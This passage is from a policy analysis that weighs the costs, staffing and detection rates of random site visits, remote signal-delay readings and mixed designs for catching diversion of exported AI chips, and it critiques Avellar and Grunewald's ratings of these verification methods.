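| 10 | 35% | 14 months | $0.4 million |
| 20 | 58% | 7 months | $0.8 million |
| 40 | 82% | 3.5 months | $1.5 million |
| 70 | 95% | 2 months | $2.6 million |

Increasing random visits from 20 to 40 a month would cost an extra $0.7 million a year and raise the chance of finding a hidden diversion within six months from 58 to 82 percent. That looks like good value next to a $10 million uncertainty about the landmark servers. A regulator that has already paid for the servers has little reason to save money by making fewer random visits.

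Whether 20 visits a month are enough depends on how many diverters can evade the remote readings. Suppose the readings catch all the others within six months. The mixed design then catches at least 95 percent of diversions in that time only if fewer than about 12 percent of diverters can evade the readings. If 20 percent can, it catches about 92 percent, slightly less than random visits alone.

The mixed design looks better on detection speed. If readings take about a week to reveal an ordinary move, the average time to detection stays below two months as long as fewer than about a quarter of diverters can hide from the readings. Nobody knows the real share, and it would probably rise as smugglers learned how the readings work. A regulator could start with 70 random visits a month and cut the number only if those visits rarely found something the readings had missed.

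### Inspectors and analysts

Staff may be harder to find than money. Aarne and Grunewald say BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year, so 840 visits would equal 56 percent of that total.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia* (2026) gives figures for estimating staffing. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, 11 officers abroad and two travelling agents made BIS's 2,988 checks, an average of about 115 per person each year, compared with 135 for officers in fiscal 2025.

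| | Random visits only | Readings, with visits only after a flag | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits as a share of 1,500 BIS checks | 56% | 1% | 17% |
| Inspectors needed if a visit takes as long as an average BIS check | 6 or 7 | Less than 1 | About 2 |
| Inspectors needed if a visit takes six working days | 23 | Less than 1 | 7 |
| Analysts to handle the readings | None | About 2 | About 2 |

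The 40 extra officers that BIS wants to post abroad could make 840 visits even if each visit took six working days, but more than half of the officers would have to work on visits full time. The mixed design would occupy about seven officers.

Most of the analysts' work has nothing to do with theft, so it is easy to overlook. Approving the fleet's chip replacements, about 4,500 a year, would take 2,250 hours at half an hour each. Looking into all 480 site outages for two hours each would take 960 hours, and spending two working days on each of 23 flags would take nearly 370. Together, this work would fill about two full-time jobs and cost $0.8 million a year, as much as the mixed design's 260 visits. The higher estimates for the landmark servers may already include some of it.

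Loosening the timing rule to k = 2 would require more analyst time. The readings would produce 334 flags, including three real ones. If a query took two hours and a video check took a day, handling the flags would take about 70 percent of an analyst's year and cost roughly $280,000. It would avoid about seven visits compared with visiting every flagged site at k = 3, saving only $21,000 to $70,000. The looser rule would therefore cost more than it saves, but it may still be worth having because it would flag small shifts sooner.

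These estimates also assume that analysts have decent software. BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Excel when CSIS studied the agency. CSIS estimated that $25 million a year for five years would modernise the agency's data systems, and that relatively modest investments could make analysts five to ten times as productive. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General later asked BIS to study the cost of replacing its manual work with automated tools. BIS declined, saying it was already introducing such tools as money allowed and that a study would be redundant.

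Better software can also create work for inspectors. CSIS warned that more productive analysts would identify more suspicious companies than existing staff could visit, so it recommended the 48 enforcement positions alongside the technology. Its plan would spend about 74 cents on those positions for every dollar spent on data systems. The mixed design, at $3,000 a visit, would spend only 6 to 31 cents on visits for every dollar spent on landmark servers. The two plans serve different purposes, but the gap suggests that a regulator could easily budget too little for follow-up.

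None of the three totals includes the investigation that follows the discovery of a diversion. BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia or Belarus in the two years the audit covered, and only seven had closed. A case generally takes four to five years. Faster detection wouldn't shorten an investigation, but BIS could use an early warning to stop the next shipment to the same buyer.

### Who pays

Under Aarne and Grunewald's proposal, importers would pay the auditors a fee of about 0.005 percent of the purchase price. Even at $10,000 a visit, the fee would be only $8.40 a chip each year. Importers would also have to provide an escort for the auditor about six times a year at each site, compared with about twice under the mixed design.

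BIS would pay 6 to 14 people to supervise the auditors. At $400,000 each, they would cost $2.4 million to $5.6 million a year, possibly twice as much as the audits themselves. Some of that would go towards supervising checks of chipmaking equipment, but private auditing is still less of a bargain for the government than the $2.5 million figure suggests.

Remote readings would shift most of the cost to chip makers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that companies such as Nvidia and AMD write the firmware and run the landmark servers, and they consider the expense low compared with these companies' profit margins. If BIS visited only flagged sites, it would pay roughly $0.9 million a year for two analysts and about 20 visits.

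The design that may cost five times as much overall as random visits could still be the cheapest for BIS. An agency with a tight budget might therefore choose it, even though it is the worst at finding hidden diversions. Under the mixed design, chip makers would pay for the servers, importers for the random visits, and BIS for the analysts and a smaller team to supervise auditors.

BIS's share depends on Congress. A U.S. House spending bill included the $450 million that BIS requested for the Commerce Department's export-control work, with no deadline for spending $180 million of it. Mondaq reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress each enforcement agent brings in three to ten times their cost in fines. His claim is about agents who build cases against companies, not officers who inspect sites, and BIS is unlikely to collect a fine from a Malaysian shell company that has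 already closed.

### How Avellar and Grunewald rate the methods

Besides requiring money and staff, a visit disturbs the site and may expose sensitive information. Avellar and Grunewald rate each method on its effectiveness and how much access it requires.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access required | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks of export documents | Low | Not invasive | Relatively established |
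| On-site inspections | High | Invasive | Established |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | Relatively established |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Relatively established |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Novel |
| Signal delay | High | Not invasive | Novel |

A "high" rating means a method is hard to evade for three kinds of opponent: well-resourced groups linked to a state, companies that buy through shell companies, and brokers set up to resell chips. "Medium" means a sophisticated opponent has ways around it, and "low" means an opponent with moderate resources could defeat it alone. The two researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests, and judged costs the same way, without a formal model.

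The paper rates signal delay "high" for effectiveness, but by its definitions "medium" seems a better fit until someone tests the method against a skilled opponent. The paper acknowledges that fast private links or a compromised landmark server could defeat the method, and a well-resourced group linked to a state could plausibly use either. The "high" rating makes signal delay look like the best method, since it is then as effective as an inspection and needs no access to the site.

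Avellar and Grunewald would add periodic video checks to signal-delay measurements and keep on-site inspections for high-risk exports and unexplained readings. Apart from the visits to risky buyers, this is close to visiting only flagged sites, so the plan would still need some random visits. If signal delay deserves only a "medium" rating, 20 visits a month may be too few.
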